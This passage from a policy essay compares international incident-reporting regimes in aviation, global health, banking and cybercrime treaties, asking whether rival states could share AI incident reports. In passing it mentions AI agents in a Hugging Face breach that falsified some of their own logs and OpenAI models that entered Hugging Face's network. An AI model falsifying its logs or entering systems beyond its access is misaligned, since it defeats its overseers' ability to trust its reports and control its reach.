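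Air crashes leave better evidence than AI incidents. Wreckage stays where it fell, and airliners carry recorders built to survive a crash. But a developer can alter a model within minutes, and agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified some of their own logs. Aviation's rule against assigning blame would be hard to copy in the EU because the AI Office both receives incident reports and enforces the law.

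### Epidemics

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations show how to write a reporting rule for harms that nobody has seen before. Until 2005 the regulations required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, which appeared in southern China in November 2002, was not on the list. China did not report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003, and the disease spread to more than two dozen countries. Governments then replaced the list with a procedure for deciding what to report, which binds nearly every country.

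Annex 2 of the new regulations has four questions:

- Is the event's impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A government that answers yes to any two of the questions must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event. It must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox. A similar test for AI could have covered the Hugging Face breach even without an injury or a large financial loss, because the event was unusual and could easily have affected systems in other countries.

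The questions require judgement, however, and governments have reasons to delay. The WHO learned of the first Covid-19 cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a local health authority's website and a disease-alert service. It asked the Chinese government for information the next day and received it on 3 January, although the regulations call for an initial reply within 24 hours. Also on 3 January, Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues, for making untrue statements. The authorities later withdrew the reprimand. A state that treats alarming content as harmful can therefore suppress early warnings of physical harm.

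Prompt reporting can also harm those who report. South Africa alerted the WHO to the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. An AI company or government might similarly fear that a quick report would lead other countries to ban its models.

The regulations partly compensate for governments' failure to report by letting the WHO act on unofficial reports and ask governments to verify them. An AI scheme could do the same with press reports and public databases. Independent checks would be harder than for a disease, though, because outside researchers usually cannot inspect a closed model without its developer's permission, whereas doctors can take a virus sample from any patient.

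Even these regulations have led to a dispute about content. Under amendments adopted in 2024, countries should develop the capacity to tackle misinformation, among other capacities. The United States rejected the amendments in 2025, and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. gave the risk of propaganda and censorship as one reason.

### One form for banks

Financial regulators have made progress on common incident reporting by letting each national authority decide which incidents banks must report. The Financial Stability Board, whose members include American, Chinese and European authorities, published its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) in April 2025. FIRE gives banks a common set of items for reporting cyberattacks and other operational failures. National authorities also set the reporting deadlines and can adopt all or only part of the format.

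FIRE addresses the complaint that a bank operating in many countries may have to describe one failure on many different forms. It is the closest precedent for a common AI reporting form with separate national labels, but it is voluntary and too new to have much of a record. Regulators also broadly agree that a payment system should not fail, so describing such a failure is easier than describing a disputed chatbot answer. FIRE covers what banks report to their regulators and does not require those regulators to share anything with other countries.

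### "Cybersecurity" or "information security"

Western governments generally use "cybersecurity" to mean protecting computers, networks and data. Russia and China often prefer "information security", which also includes protecting society from harmful information. According to Lawfare, a national security publication, Russia's proposals for an information security treaty date back to 1998, and China joined one of them in 2011.

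The two ideas led to very different agreements. The Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention lists crimes that each member must include in its own law, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization's *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security*, which China, Russia and four Central Asian states signed in 2009, lists threats to individuals, society and the state. One is the spread of information harmful to another country's political system or its "spiritual, moral and cultural environment". An annex gives "distorting the picture" of a state's political system or policies as an example.

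| | Budapest Convention | Shanghai agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | A crime | Part of cybercrime |
| Child abuse material | A crime | Part of cybercrime |
| Information harmful to a state's political system | Not included | A major threat |
| Help between members | Required in criminal cases, with grounds for refusal | No duty to provide information |

The Shanghai agreement shows that governments can agree to call political content a threat if they already hold similar views. But they agreed to do little about it together. The agreement lists cybercrime and terrorism as separate areas of cooperation, while harmful political information falls only under general ones such as joint monitoring. It does not require members to share any information.

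Western governments have also disagreed about content. The Budapest Convention's drafters put a ban on racist and xenophobic material in a separate protocol because the United States could not accept it under the First Amendment. The main convention had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), but fewer than half of them have joined the protocol.

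Russia never signed the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which Russian officials thought infringed their country's sovereignty. According to EU Cyber Direct, a European policy project, China is neither a party nor an observer to the convention and consistently backed Russia's efforts to negotiate a UN treaty instead.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Russia got a UN cybercrime treaty, but without most of the content it wanted. It had sought to cover extremism, subversion and "discrediting the authorities", according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. China proposed a ban on the "dissemination of false information", according to The Record's *China proposes UN treaty criminalizes ‘dissemination of false information’*. The final text includes none of these offences. Russia complained during the last round of talks that the draft was not comprehensive,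 according to CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*.

The Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) reproduces the treaty. Most of its offences concern hacking, interference with data or systems, and online forgery and fraud. It also covers money laundering, child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent.

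Several of the treaty's articles protect people accused of political offences. Under Article 6, nothing in the treaty permits states to suppress human rights, including freedom of expression. A state can refuse another state's request for help if the act would not be a crime under its own law, or if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request was made to punish someone for their political opinions. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) reports that Iran called for votes to remove human rights safeguards and lost every vote.

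But the treaty's rules on evidence can still apply to political content. States must help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Inciting subversion meets that test in China, so a Chinese prosecutor could ask Germany for the account records of someone accused of writing subversive essays. Germany could refuse, but the treaty does not oblige it to, and a government friendlier to China might hand over the records.

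Human rights groups consider the safeguards too weak. ARTICLE 19 (2024), which campaigns for free expression, points out that Article 6 relies on each state's existing human rights obligations. China has signed but never ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. The *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* from epicenter.works adds that the convention has no procedure for suspending states that systematically abuse human rights. These criticisms are sound, because a right to refuse requests protects people only if the government receiving them wants to refuse.

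The convention would also fit many AI incidents poorly. Its hacking offence requires intent, and OpenAI does not appear to have intended its models to enter Hugging Face's network. Criminal treaties help police find a culprit, but an AI incident report should be useful even if nobody committed a crime.

The UN General Assembly adopted the UN Cybercrime Convention in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It had 96 signatories by 4 December 2026, including China, Russia and the United Kingdom, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The United States has not signed, and said after the Hanoi ceremony that it was still reviewing the treaty, according to The Record. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified it.

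### Another attempt to add content

Negotiators could still extend the treaty to political content. The General Assembly has asked the same UN committee to negotiate a protocol with additional offences, and a formal session will run from 18 to 29 January 2027, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Draft EU submission in view of the formal session* (2026).

*What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that China wants the protocol to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. China also proposes that companies providing advertising, payments or technical support could be liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's longer draft includes extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content.

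The EU wants evidence that new offences are needed, and says any additions should be narrow and specific to cybercrime. The United Kingdom would first ask whether the convention and other international agreements leave a real gap. According to CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements*, the United States doubts that countries should negotiate a protocol before the convention has taken effect, while Brazil supports the process but warns against offences that too few countries agree on.

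China's proposal to make spreading AI-generated falsehoods an international offence would strengthen its case for treating them as AI incidents, but would not settle who decides what is false. Police might have investigated Li Wenliang under such an offence if he had used a chatbot to write his warning.

### Does the trigger have to be physical?

The precedents mostly support the hypothesis about what rivals can agree to. Rival states have agreed to report releases of radiation, injuries in aircraft and the spread of disease, but have repeatedly failed to agree on political speech. Nuclear and health rules also followed disasters that showed governments how silence could hurt them, so the type of event that triggers a report may not be the only reason those rules succeeded.

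A physical trigger does much less to ensure that governments keep their promises. The ruthenium cloud, the unpublished crash report and the delay over Covid-19 all involved physical events. Reports are more reliable when other countries can detect the event themselves, and less so when the facts might embarrass a government or hurt its trade.

Countries can also cooperate on incidents that cause no physical damage. Hacking and online fraud often cause none, yet China, Russia and most EU countries have signed a treaty that covers both. Investigators usually don't have to agree about politics to establish that someone entered a computer or took money. Countries can also have reason to share reports of incidents whose effects don't cross a border. Most plane crashes do their damage in one country, but other countries want the report because their airlines fly the same type of aircraft. Countries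 that use the same AI model have a similar reason to share.

Child sexual abuse material is the strongest counterexample, because governments cooperate against it even though it is content. The Budapest Convention, the Shanghai agreement and the UN treaty all cover it. US law requires online companies to report such material when they find it, and a national clearing house passes many of those reports to police abroad. Investigators from dozens of countries share an Interpol database of images and videos to identify victims.

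Countries do not fully agree even here. When Qatar ratified the UN treaty, it refused to be bound by the articles on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Qatar said the articles contradict Islamic law, its national legislation and its values, but did not specify which provisions it objected to. It may not want to endorse the exemptions that the articles allow for some consensual images. The reservation does not show that Qatar tolerates child abuse.

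This counterexample suggests that rival governments can cooperate on content if they already ban much the same material and none can use the ban against its critics. Political content meets neither condition. Terrorist propaganda only partly meets the first, because nearly every government bans it but many define terrorism differently. Some also apply the word to their opponents.

AI could weaken the agreement on child abuse material as well. The UN treaty lets countries limit the offence to material that shows an existing person, so a wholly synthetic image could be a crime in one country and lawful in another. Governments that want to try sharing reports about AI-generated content could start with reports on models that produce sexual images of real children.
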